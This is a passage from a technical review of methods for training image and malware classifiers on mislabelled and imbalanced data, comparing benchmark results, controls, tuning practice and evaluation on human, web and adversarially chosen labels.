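**Win rate**, the share of rival methods that a method beats in an average setting, looks different but gives the same order. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, proves that

win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (number of methods − 1)

so CurveNet's average rank of 6.1 among ten methods means that it beats 43% of its rivals in an average setting.

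A method's **regret** in a setting is the best score there minus the method's own score. Averaging regret ranks the methods in the same order as mean accuracy, because a method's average regret is 79.81, the average of the best scores in the ten settings, minus its mean accuracy. The largest regret is more useful because it shows the most accuracy a user could lose in any setting by always choosing that method. Unlike a method's lowest accuracy, it does not penalize a method for a setting in which every method does badly. DivideMix with Balanced Softmax ranks third by mean accuracy, but its largest regret is 27 points, more than that of three methods in the table with lower mean accuracy.

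Ranking methods by their average score, such as mean accuracy, can pick a different winner from ranking them within each test and then averaging the ranks, as *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) points out. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (September 2026), which introduced a loss called BARGE, reports an example. With correct labels on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, BARGE had the best average rank over 12 matched runs, but logit adjustment had a lower average error.

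The same paper averages the error over six settings with wrong labels and rare classes, two from each of three image sets. Plain training (73.61%) again beat several specialised losses, including the focal loss (74.46%) and class-balanced weights (73.84%). BARGE had the lowest error in all six settings, so any of the summaries would put it first. It averaged 70.00%, against 72.32% for logit adjustment, and more than a third of that lead came from one CIFAR-10 setting.

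Other recent benchmarks report several summaries. *Revisiting Long-tailed Image Classification* (2023) varies the class sizes of the test set and reports the average, lowest and highest accuracy, and the spread. *CalArena* (2026), which compares methods for correcting a classifier's confidence, reports average win rates with confidence intervals and the absolute size of the improvements.

Win rates may also be harder to game than averages. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a language model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On a suite of 24 tasks, the median was 22 tasks under win rate and 13 under the arithmetic mean. The CIFAR equivalent would be tuning a method for a few severe settings, which can give it the best grid average but would hardly change its win rate.

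A full table also lets readers check the average. *Dynamic Loss For Robust Learning* reports a last-epoch average of 30.72% for FaMUS on CIFAR-100, but the ten scores in the table average 37.50%. With the correct average, FaMUS ranks above ELR+ (34.96%) instead of below it.

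## Controls, tuning and repeated runs: what produces the reported gains

A gain over plain training shows that a method helps, but not which part is responsible. Ren and colleagues tested one explanation for the success of L2RW, their method of learning weights from trusted images, by replacing the learned weights with random ones. They drew a weight for each image in a batch from a normal distribution centred on zero, set negative weights to zero, and divided by the batch total. About half the images in every batch therefore get zero weight, whatever their labels. The table gives results for this control and several others at a noise rate of 40%.

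| Method | Uniform noise, CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise, CIFAR-100 | Background flip, CIFAR-10 | Background flip, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.97 | 50.66 | 59.54 | 37.82 |
| Random weights | 86.06 | 58.01 | 69.51 | 36.56 |
| Trusted images only | 46.64 | 9.94 | 15.90 | 8.06 |
| Plain, then fine-tuning | 78.66 | 54.52 | 82.82 | 54.23 |
| Plain with early stopping, then fine-tuning | – | – | 85.19 | 55.22 |
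| L2RW | 86.92 | 61.34 | 86.73 | 59.30 |

Under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, random weights recover 18.1 of the 19.0 points that L2RW gains. The remaining 0.86 points are more than chance would explain, but the lead shrinks to 0.37 points if the randomly weighted network is also fine-tuned on the trusted images. So almost none of the gain in this setting depends on knowing which images are mislabelled. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser. Every image has the same weight on average, so the average update points the same way as in plain training, but each update is noisier. A batch of 100 randomly weighted images is about as noisy as a batch of 32 equally weighted ones. Noisier updates make it harder to memorise individual labels, and a network that doesn't memorise them can do well under uniform noise because the true class is by far the most common label.

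The result is different for background flips, where random weights recover 10 of the 27 points on CIFAR-10 and L2RW adds the other 17, so regularisation can't be the main explanation. Background flips concentrate a class's wrong labels on a single class, so a small error in what the network learns can change its prediction, whereas uniform noise spreads the wrong labels thinly. The CIFAR-100 figure for random weights is doubtful, because the same table gives an identical 36.56 ± 0.44 for a control that weights each class by its share of correct labels.

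The comparison tables for Meta-Weight-Net and CMW-Net omit random weights. At 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the 86.06% that another paper reported for random weights would have beaten seven of the twelve methods that Shu and colleagues (2019) compared, including Co-teaching and fine-tuning. The comparison is reasonable because plain training scored almost the same in that paper (67.97%) as in Shu and colleagues' (68.07%).

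### What fine-tuning and early stopping achieve

Training on the trusted images alone gives very poor results, so L2RW must be learning from the corrupted images too. But the trusted images help much more when the network has already trained on the corrupted set. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on them adds 11 points to the accuracy of plain training under uniform noise and 23 points under background flips, where there are only 100 of them. If plain training also stops early, before the network memorises the wrong labels, fine-tuning raises accuracy to 85.19% under background flips. This achieves 94% of L2RW's gain over plain training without trial updates or learned weights, and leaves L2RW ahead by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100.

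Ren and colleagues also gave one competing method the true share of correct labels in each class, which no user would know. Background flips put all the wrong labels in one class, so this control mainly reduces the weight of that class. After fine-tuning, it scored 85.98% on CIFAR-10, 0.75 points below L2RW. Reweighting whole classes can therefore recover most of the accuracy lost to background flips, without assessing individual images.

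Early stopping can matter as much as the choice of method. S-Model, which adds a network layer to represent the transition matrix, improved from 68.93% to 79.24% when Ren and colleagues stopped it early. If they had reported only its last-epoch score, L2RW's lead would have looked about 10 points larger. L2RW kept its accuracy without early stopping, which is a practical advantage because deciding when to stop requires some data.

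These controls do not account for every gain. Wu and colleagues relabelled 60% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class as one other class. Plain training scored 40.24%, fine-tuning on 50 trusted images lowered this to 23.07%, and training with weights learned from 50 randomly chosen trusted images scored 76.02%. Fine-tuning has to undo the wrong classes the network has learned, and 50 images are too few for that. Reweighting uses the 50 images to pick out the roughly 20,000 correctly labelled training images, and the network learns from those. The fine-tuning scores varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 7.58 points), and a gentler procedure might have done less harm, but it would have to gain 53 points to match the learned weights.

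### How the trusted set affects the result

L2RW needs few trusted images. Ren and colleagues varied their number on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped to one class. With only 15 images for all ten classes, accuracy fell by only about two points, and it did not improve beyond 100 images. Fine-tuning lost much more accuracy with 15 images and caught up with L2RW at about 1,000. Ren and colleagues conclude that L2RW uses the trusted set more as a regulariser than as a source of training data. For a user who can label 1,000 images, fine-tuning therefore reaches similar accuracy with less computation, at least for this kind of noise.

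Which images the set contains matters more when it is small. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise and learned the weights from 50 trusted images:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.74 |
| Fine-tuning on random trusted images | 78.46 |
| Learned weights, random trusted images | 73.56 |
| Learned weights, images the network is surest about | 74.76 |
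| Learned weights, images chosen by clustering gradients | 80.36 |

Weights learned from randomly chosen trusted images gave worse results than no weights. If a training image's gradient has a dot product close to zero with the trusted gradients, its weight hardly changes, so the method can't separate good images from bad ones. Wu and colleagues therefore look for trusted images whose gradients have large dot products, positive or negative, with those of the training images. They cluster the gradients and pick the image nearest the centre of each cluster.

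They tested the explanation on MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong, by measuring how often a correctly labelled image had a higher weight than a mislabelled one. Among the 1,000 images nearest the boundary between classes, this happened 59% of the time with random trusted images, where guessing gives 50%, and 78% and 85% of the time with the two versions of the clustering method. Computing gradients for the version in the table took 2.5 hours. The other version, which uses only the last layer, took three minutes and scored 80.15% on CIFAR-10, so the extra computation improved accuracy very little.

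The trusted labels may also be wrong. If all cats had the scores and features of the cat photograph in the earlier examples, the gradient of a training cat labelled "truck" would have a dot product of −0.245 with the gradient of a correctly labelled trusted cat, and +1.33 with the gradient of a trusted cat also labelled "truck". One wrong trusted image would cancel more than five correct ones, because a wrong label produces a much longer gradient. In this example, L2RW gives mislabelled training cats a positive weight once more than 16% of the trusted cats are labelled "truck". Trusted-label errors spread over several classes do less harm because their gradients partly cancel.

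CMW-Net takes its trusted images from the corrupted training set by choosing those with the lowest loss, so some may be mislabelled. Shu and colleagues (2022) compared these images with a separate clean set at several noise rates and judged them a workable substitute. The method works as long as the lowest-loss images are correctly labelled. That assumption is weakest for feature-dependent noise at 70%, which may be why Meta-Weight-Net did worse than plain training there on CIFAR-10. CurveNet also lost most of its gain when low-loss images replaced its trusted ones.

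### The same method in different papers

Published scores for the same method at the same stated noise rate can differ by more than the reported gains. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a stated uniform noise rate of 40%.

| Method | Ren and colleagues (2018) | Shu and colleagues (2019) | Shu and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.97 | 68.07 | 77.52 |
| Reed, hard version | 69.66 | 81.26 | – |
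| MentorNet | 76.6 | 87.33 | – |
| L2RW | 86.92 | 86.92 | 87.18 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | – | 89.27 | 86.53 |

Meta-Weight-Net leads L2RW by 2.35 points in its own paper but trails it by 0.65 points in the 2022 rerun. With three runs, that deficit is about one standard error, so the two methods are effectively tied in this comparison. Elsewhere in the rerun, Meta-Weight-Net still leads by 1.4 points at 60% uniform noise and by 9.5 points on CIFAR-100 at 40% uniform noise.

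A difference in how noise was defined explains part of the lost lead. The L2RW score in the 2019 table appears to be copied from Ren and colleagues, whose runs had 40% of the labels wrong, against 36% for the other methods. In the 2022 rerun, L2RW loses 0.13 to 0.31 points for each extra percentage point of wrong labels. The four extra percentage points of wrong labels would therefore have lowered its 2019 score by 0.5 to 1.2 points, up to half of Meta-Weight-Net's lead.

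The trusted set may also explain some of the reported gains. In 2022, Meta-Weight-Net scored 2.7 points lower when it learned from low-loss training images instead of 1,000 clean ones. The choice of network probably affects the ranking less. Under flip noise, Meta-Weight-Net's lead over plain training was nearly the same with WRN-28-10 as with ResNet-32 (Shu et al., 2019).

Plain training gained 9.5 points between 2019 and 2022. The trusted set and the noise definition can't explain the gain, since plain training uses no trusted images and both papers draw labels from all ten classes. Training grew from 40 epochs to 120, with a low learning rate for the last 40 instead of the last four, but this should have lowered the score by giving the network more time to memorise wrong labels. The most likely cause is the change of network, because WRN-28-10 has more than three times as many parameters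 as PreAct ResNet-18. The 2022 score is also an average over the last ten epochs. Nobody changed these factors one at a time, so the attribution is a guess. At a stated noise rate of 60%, the scores differ even more. Plain training scored 53.12% in 2019, 73.63% in 2022 and 77.74% in Wu and colleagues' experiment, which had the most wrong labels of the three.

Two papers can report similar scores for plain training and still disagree on other methods. The hard version of Reed's method, which trains on a blend of the given label and the network's own prediction, scored 12 points higher in a 2019 paper than in Ren and colleagues' 2018 paper, with the same network and stated noise rate. Ren and colleagues trained about three times as long, and differences in schedule and tuning probably explain the gap. They also took MentorNet's score from the MentorNet paper, which used a much deeper network.

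A single column can also mix copied and new results. For CIFAR-10 at an imbalance factor of 100, the 2022 table repeats the 2019 scores for plain training and L2RW but gives lower scores for Meta-Weight-Net (73.57%, down from 75.21%) and class-balanced weights (72.37%, down from 74.57%). CMW-Net's lead over class-balanced weights is 6.5 points with the new figure and would be 4.3 with the old one. For CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise, the same paper lists DivideMix at 76.90% in one table and 77.3% in another, probably the last-epoch and best-epoch scores respectively.

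### Tuning when the validation labels are wrong too

Meta-Weight-Net is supposed to adapt to either imbalanced classes or wrong labels, but its paper uses different settings for each. The weighting network's learning rate was 0.00001 for imbalance and 0.001 for wrong labels. CMW-Net used 0.0001 and 0.001, respectively. Someone who doesn't know which problem their data has can't choose between these settings, and the wrong choice may lower accuracy considerably. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with class imbalance alone, the version set up for wrong labels scored 5 to 8 points below the version set up for imbalance, though the two may differ in more than the learning rate.

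Many researchers tune on validation images with correct labels. A user with thousands of such images could train on them instead, so the scores overstate what the method achieves on corrupted data alone. Ren and colleagues use a noisy validation set, which is closer to practice.

Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, measured how much performance is lost under realistic tuning. They compared 13 methods for learning from crowd workers' labels on 35 datasets of music, images and text, in which 11% to 87% of the combined labels were wrong. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings, such as learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and selected one by cross-validation on the noisy labels. They then tested it on correct labels with five new random starts.

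Every method did badly with default settings, and also with settings tuned for a plain classifier on each dataset, even though that tuning used the true labels. A comparison that, for fairness, gives every method the settings tuned for plain training can therefore put the defences at a disadvantage. Tuning on true labels gave the best results overall, but tuning on noisy labels was nearly as good. The most reliable way to tune on noisy labels was to rank each combination of settings by several imperfect measures of error and choose the one with the best average rank.

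Tuning also changed the ranking of the methods. On one set of news articles, the method ranked first with default settings fell to fifth after tuning, and the ninth rose to first. Herde and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier comparisons in their field and found none that tuned systematically on noisy labels. Crowdsourced data record who gave each label and often include several labels per item. The CIFAR sets do neither, so tuning on noisy labels may work less well for the weighting methods in this report.

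Tuning can also hide the effect of the rule that decides which labels look wrong. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared such rules in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, using a nine-layer network whose training settings they had tuned with noisy validation labels. Each rule flagged as many images as there were wrong labels, and the table shows the percentage of wrong labels each one missed. The margin is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the labelled class.

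| Rule | CIFAR-10, one-class flip 20% | CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | CIFAR-100, one-class flip 20% | CIFAR-100, uniform 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the last epoch | 13.3 | 8.5 | 49.3 | 12.6 |
| Loss, averaged over epochs | 15.6 | 6.0 | 47.1 | 9.8 |
| Margin, averaged over epochs | 8.3 | 5.6 | 22.2 | 9.0 |
| Margin of the averaged probabilities | 6.1 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 9.5 |

No rule was best everywhere. The margin of the averaged probabilities was near the top throughout, and Pickler and colleagues recommend it when the kind of noise is unknown. The loss in the last epoch, the rule closest to the one in Co-teaching, missed almost half the flipped labels on CIFAR-100. A defence built on the loss could therefore improve a great deal by changing only this rule, without a new weighting or relabelling method. The test gives each rule the true number of wrong labels, which a user would have to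 estimate.

For rare classes, ordinary tuning may achieve much of what special methods do. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) reported in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* that adjusting the batch size, data augmentation, optimiser and label smoothing of a standard training procedure can match the best specialised methods. (Label smoothing replaces the 1 for the labelled class with a slightly smaller number and shares the rest among the other classes.) The CIFAR tables for learned weights compare them with plain training under one fixed recipe, so it is unknown how much of Meta-Weight-Net's 4.9-point gain at an imbalance factor of 100 would remain if plain training had received the same tuning effort.

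### How many runs a one-point gain needs

Many of the leads in these comparisons are about one point. Suppose that a new method really is one point better and that both methods vary equally from run to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs approximately

runs = 16 × (standard deviation / gain)²

plus one or two more when the number is small. The table applies this to spreads from the CIFAR experiments.

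| Standard deviation | Where a spread of about this size occurs | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Meta-Weight-Net, 40% uniform noise (2019) | 3 |
| 0.5 | Meta-Weight-Net, same setting (2022) | 6 |
| 1 | Plain training, same setting (2019) | 17 |
| 2 | Plain training, 20% flip noise (2019) | 64 |
| 3 | Sugawara and colleagues' simple design, factor 100, 40% flip noise | 143 |
| 5 | Their largest design, factor 100, 40% uniform noise | 394 |

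Papers usually report three to five runs, which is enough to detect a one-point gain only when results vary least between runs. With a standard deviation of one point, three runs can reliably detect a gap of about three points. Settings that combine corrupted labels with imbalanced classes are the hardest test of a weighting method. They also vary the most between runs, and no one has run them hundreds of times.

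Comparing two methods takes far fewer runs when the runs are matched. If both methods get the same wrong labels and the same starting weights, as Koyun arranged for optimisers, part of the variation is common to both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 15 runs are needed instead of the 64 in the table. The spread also depends on what changes between runs. In Ren and colleagues' background-flip experiment, each of the five runs used a different class as the background, so the reported interval includes differences in difficulty between classes.

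Repeated runs do not remove the bias that comes from picking the best of many attempts. Suppose a researcher tries 50 equally good combinations of settings whose test scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest score will exceed the average by about 1.1 points by luck alone. If the competing method was run with only one combination, the table will show a gain of about one point where none exists. Selecting on validation data and then testing with new random starts, as Herde and colleagues did, removes this bias.

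## Tests on labels that people, web pages or attackers got wrong

Almost all the rankings so far come from labels corrupted at random. People, by contrast, confuse a cat with a dog far more often than with a truck, and a web search for one class can return pictures that belong to none of the listed classes. Anyone choosing a defence for real data needs to know whether the rankings hold for these kinds of errors.

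### Human labels for the CIFAR images

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to relabel the CIFAR training images. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and one labelled each CIFAR-100 image. The original labels are almost all correct, so comparing them with the new ones shows which new labels are wrong. The resulting datasets are CIFAR-10N, which comes in several versions, and CIFAR-100N.

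| Set | Label used | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | majority vote of the three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, random 1 | the first worker's label | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | a wrong label, if any of the three workers gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | the only worker's label | 40.2% |

If three workers each mislabelled 17% to 18% of the images independently, 43% to 45% of the images would have at least one wrong label. The actual share is 40.2%, so the workers were slightly prone to mislabel the same images. The "worst" version is a stress test, because nobody with three labels for an image would deliberately keep a wrong one. Taking the majority vote would give a noise rate of 9%.

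Human errors differ from uniform noise in three ways. First, people confuse similar classes more often. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels are in the same group of five similar classes as the true label, compared with about 4% (four of the 99 wrong classes) under random replacement. Second, workers use some class names more than others, so the labelled classes are uneven even though the true classes are balanced. Third, the chance of an error depends on the picture, which no transition matrix can describe.

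Wei, Zhu and colleagues tested how much the last difference matters by making simulated copies of their sets with the same transition matrix, and so the same noise rate and class confusions, as the human labels. Co-teaching and ELR (the early-learning regularisation of Liu and colleagues) did worse than plain training on the simulated copy of the "worst" labels, but beat it by about six points on the human labels. Matching the noise rate and class confusions was therefore not enough to predict whether a method would beat plain training.

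Robust losses improve accuracy less on these labels than the simulated tests suggest. *ε-Softmax* (2025) gives the accuracies below, averaged over five runs. AGCE is a later variant of generalised cross-entropy.

| Method | Aggregate | Random 1 | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.77 | 85.02 | 77.69 | 55.50 |
| Forward correction | 88.24 | 86.88 | 79.79 | 57.01 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.85 | 87.61 | 80.66 | 56.73 |
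| AGCE | 88.81 | 87.88 | 81.43 | – |

Generalised cross-entropy gains 3 points over plain training on the "worst" labels, compared with almost 10 at a stated 40% uniform noise in the 2022 tests of Shu and colleagues. Human errors explain only part of this difference. The table reports best-epoch accuracy, which leaves out most of the harm that memorisation does to plain training, while the 2022 figures average the last ten epochs. With majority-vote labels, generalised cross-entropy gains only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

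Newer losses do better on CIFAR-100N. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 62.17% for its method, ANTIDOTE, and 61.78% for the ε-softmax loss combined with mean absolute error. Both are more than six points above plain training, again at the best epoch.

### Finding human errors after the network has learned them

Rules that flag images by their loss work early in training and fail later, once the network has fitted the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, instead look for wrong labels after training, using the direction of each image's gradient and ignoring its size.

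A network gives a photograph of a cat, wrongly labelled "truck", probabilities of 0.665 for "cat", 0.245 for "dog" and 0.090 for "truck". The gradients of the loss with respect to the three scores are then 0.665, 0.245 and −0.910. If the network later fits the label and the probabilities become 0.007, 0.003 and 0.99, the gradients are 0.007, 0.003 and −0.01. They are 91 times smaller, but their proportions have hardly changed. Li and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to any parameter contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the given label. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels this factor, which otherwise makes a wrong label look harmless once the network has fitted it.

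The test, which they call the label-swap audit, has four steps:

1. For each image, take the absolute values of the gradient in the last four blocks of the network and divide them by their sum.
2. Average these patterns over all the images with the same label.
3. Find the other class whose average pattern is most like the image's own, and recompute the image's pattern as if it had that label.
4. Flag the image if the new label fits better than the old one.

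Li and colleagues trained two ImageNet-pretrained networks on noisy labels for 40 epochs, by which point the networks had fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. The next table shows how often a mislabelled image scored as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, where guessing gives 50%. The figures are for ViT-S, the smaller of two commonly used vision transformers.

| Labels | Share of wrong labels | Loss | Label-swap audit |
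|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 75.7% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | stated 60% | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 79.9% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform noise | stated 60% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Food-101N, web labels | 18.4% | 81.6% | 87.6% |
| Food-101, uniform noise | stated 40% | 85.9% | 98.4% |

In every pair, natural errors are harder for the audit to detect than random ones, although the natural noise rate is lower. The audit mainly misses errors between easily confused classes. On CIFAR-100N, it flagged 28% of the errors within groups of similar classes, compared with 54% of those between groups.

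Someone who controls the training doesn't need the audit. After two epochs, the loss alone ranked the "worst" labels correctly 98.0% of the time, better than the audit of the finished network. At that point the network disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, close to the true noise rate of 39.4%. Co-teaching and similar methods require the noise rate as an input, and people usually have to guess it. The disagreement rate is a less reliable estimate when classes are hard to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, the network also disagreed with 8.8% of the correct labels.

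When Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained again, accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points. The four settings with 60% uniform noise raised the average gain considerably, as they gained between 28 and 47 points. The other 18, which include all the human and web labels, must have gained about five to seven points on average. In the 11 settings with ViT-S, removing the flagged images gave 90.2% accuracy, and removing those with the highest final loss gave 85.8%. Confident learning, which trains four further networks to find label errors, gave 90.3%.

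### Wrong pictures from a web search

Web collections usually have one unknown noise rate, so they can't be used to measure how a method performs as noise increases. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built sets of web images with ten known noise rates from 0% to 80%. They started from Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). For each class they collected pictures through Google image search, and three to five people judged whether each picture matched its class, making about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 pictures. The researchers then replaced a chosen share of the original training images with mismatched web pictures and kept the original labels.

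This recipe puts a wrong picture under a label, rather than changing the label of a picture as simulated noise does. The wrong pictures often resemble the right ones, and many show things outside the list of classes. Jiang and colleagues found that networks lost much less accuracy to web noise than to uniform noise at the same rate, probably because training on pictures of things outside the list can't make a network confuse one class on the list with another. They also found that networks trained with web noise did not clearly learn general patterns before memorising, and small-loss rules depend on that order.

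Web noise harms accuracy less than simulated noise does, so defences have less to recover. "Beyond Synthetic Noise" introduced MentorMix, which combines MentorNet's image weights with mixup. At a noise rate of 50%, MentorMix improved accuracy by 16.3% under simulated noise and by 2.4% under web noise.

### Clothes, food and animals

The most common tests on natural errors use four sets of photographs. Clothing1M, labelled from sellers' descriptions, has 14 classes, and about 38.5% of its labels are wrong. Food-101N has 310,000 pictures of 101 dishes from search engines and review sites, and about 20% of its labels are wrong. Animal-10N has 50,000 training pictures of five pairs of animals that look alike, and people mislabelled about 8% of them. WebVision has 2.2 million pictures found by searching for the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and mini WebVision keeps the first 50 classes.

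Sun and colleagues collected published scores for three of them and added their own method, which rescales the class scores at random.

| Set | Plain training | Meta-Weight-Net | DivideMix | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | 68.94 | 73.72 | 74.76 | 75.19 |
| Food-101N | 81.67 | 84.72 | – | 86.24 |
| Animal-10N | 79.4 | – | – | 85.8 |

Meta-Weight-Net gains 4.8 points over plain training on Clothing1M, compared with 21 on CIFAR-10 with a stated 40% of uniform noise, although the share of wrong labels is nearly as high on Clothing1M. The plain-training score for Clothing1M comes from earlier literature. Differences in training may explain part of the gap between the two gains. The Clothing1M networks start from ImageNet pretraining and train for only about ten epochs, so they have less time to memorise wrong labels and a defence has less to prevent. Meta-Weight-Net and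 Sun and colleagues' method also learn from the set's 14,000 clean validation images, which plain training does not use. CurveNet reached 74.41% on Clothing1M.

The leading methods are too close to rank. On Clothing1M, ELR (74.81%), DivideMix, CoDis (74.92%) and the method of Sun and colleagues lie within 0.43 points of one another. The test set has about 10,000 pictures. Suppose that two networks differ on 10% of them, in the sense that one is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the gap between their scores is then

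√(0.10 / 10,000) = 0.32 points

so a gap of 0.43 is little more than one standard error, even before counting the variation between training runs.

Sun and colleagues had no clean images for Animal-10N, so they used the 1,000 training images with the lowest loss as the trusted set. Accuracy was 81.4% when they selected these images without regard to class and 85.8% when they selected 100 from each class. This 4.4-point gap is larger than the 2.7 points separating the five earlier methods in their comparison, so how they selected the images mattered more than the choice of method.

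*Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) also reports that several methods with strong results on simulated noise do worse on Animal-10N, and suggests that their designers may have tuned them to artificial errors. Its own method scores 84.3%, the best in its table, but the table omits the 85.8% that Sun and colleagues reached with a network of the same family.

The methods differ more clearly on Mini WebVision. DivideMix, which relabels suspect images, reached 77.32% accuracy, against 63.58% for Co-teaching and 63.00% for MentorNet, which only select or weight images. As on CIFAR with uniform noise, weighting alone does worse than methods that also correct labels. DivideMix also trains two networks together and blends images with mixup, so relabelling can't explain all of the nearly 14-point gap.

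### Errors in the test sets

Some test labels are also wrong, which makes test scores less reliable. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag suspect labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked people to check them. On average, the checkers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. They confirmed 54 errors among the 10,000 test labels in CIFAR-10 (0.54%) and 585 among the 10,000 in CIFAR-100 (5.85%). These are minimum counts, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

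If the label errors were unrelated to the networks' predictions, they would only shrink the gaps between methods slightly. A true lead of one percentage point on CIFAR-100 would show up as about 0.94 points. But wrong test labels can also favour one method over another. A network that has learned the annotators' habits may agree with a wrong label, while a better network may be marked wrong for giving the right answer. Two networks that differed only on those 585 images could score up to 5.85 points apart.

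Errors in the test labels affect many of the comparisons in the earlier tables. At 20% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, ANNE with TRACE led NegScale by 0.3 points, or 30 images. On CIFAR-10 the lead was 0.2 points, or 20 images, which is fewer than the 54 known label errors in its test set. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled test images rose by 6%. They advise against choosing models by accuracy on uncorrected labels.

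### Malware families

Security data can have both corrupted labels and imbalanced classes, and attackers cause some of the label errors. Analysts who sort malicious Android programs into families usually take the family names from antivirus engines. Malware authors disguise their code to escape those engines, which also leads the engines to assign wrong families. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which more than 60% of malicious programs were disguised, and in which disguise changed the family label of 60% to 75% of programs.

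The dataset combines two public collections and contains 11,455 programs in 74 families, the largest 119 times the size of the smallest. A chosen share of the programs was disguised, and the table shows results with 40% disguised by encrypting their text strings. Results are measured in macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each family and then averages over the families, so a rare family counts as much as a common one.

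| Method | Designed for | All families | Rare families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | – | 0.580 | 0.486 |
| LDAM | rare classes | 0.517 | 0.389 |
| MentorMix | wrong labels | 0.527 | 0.352 |
| MORSE | both | 0.646 | 0.559 |
| RoMaC (Zhang and colleagues) | both | 0.698 | 0.648 |

The two specialist methods do worse than the plain network, as several did on the CIFAR grids with both corrupted labels and imbalanced classes. But the result depends on the kind of disguise. With three kinds mixed together at the same rate, LDAM and MentorMix scored about 0.65 and the plain network scored 0.609.

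RoMaC removes the labels of the 10% of programs with the highest loss, has the network relabel them, and gives the new labels of rare families little weight. It then averages six networks whose class weights range from equal to inverse frequency, so it doesn't have to choose one weighting from unreliable class counts. In a test with 30% of the programs disguised, a single class weighting raised macro-F1 only from 0.645 to 0.658. Six different weightings raised it to 0.694, relabelling raised it to 0.738, and the full method raised it to 0.803.

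RoMaC's results depended heavily on the share of labels it removed. With 40% of the programs disguised, macro-F1 was 0.698 when it removed 10% of the labels and 0.433 when it removed 50%, because many of the additional labels it removed were correct. Zhang and colleagues saw the same weakness on an imbalanced CIFAR-100, where 73.8% of the network's confident guesses for rare classes were wrong. Disguise alters a program's measured features as well as its label, so the RoMaC experiment can't show how much of the damage comes from the labels alone.

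### Errors that someone chose

The overall noise rate is a poor measure of the harm when errors are concentrated. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, study small subgroups within a class, such as waterbirds photographed on land. If such a subgroup makes up 5% of the data and 40% of its labels are wrong, those errors affect only 2% of all labels. They found that a method that corrects labels using similar examples worked well when noise was evenly spread but much worse when the errors were concentrated in small subgroups. They therefore report the accuracy of the worst subgroup, which an average over the whole test set can hide.

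Research on data poisoning shows that deliberately chosen wrong labels do more damage than the same number of random ones. It also shows that an attacker can target a few particular inputs and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. If a classifier gets 50 more of 10,000 test images wrong, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point, which is less than the spread between runs in many of the CIFAR experiments.

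Let *A* be the accuracy that a defence reaches on a given set of training labels. The two kinds of test then measure different things:

random noise: the average of *A* over label sets drawn at random

attack: the lowest *A* over all label sets that the attacker could produce

The lowest accuracy cannot exceed the average for the same number of changed labels, and it may be far below it. Repeating the experiment with new random labels makes the estimate of the average more precise but does not bring it closer to the worst case. The proofs for symmetric losses do not cover the worst case either, because they assume that errors follow a fixed random rule.

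Methods that learn weights from a trusted set are also vulnerable to errors in that set, because it determines which training images count. In the earlier example of cats labelled "truck", 16 wrong labels among 100 trusted cats would be enough to make L2RW favour the mislabelled training images, while a training class of 5,000 could contain thousands of errors without the same effect. CMW-Net and similar methods pick their trusted images from the training data, so anyone who can alter that data can also influence which images are trusted.

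A claim of security therefore needs other evidence, such as a test in which the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it, with accuracy reported for the worst class and for the targeted inputs, or a proof that a prediction stays the same unless the attacker changes more than a stated number of labels.
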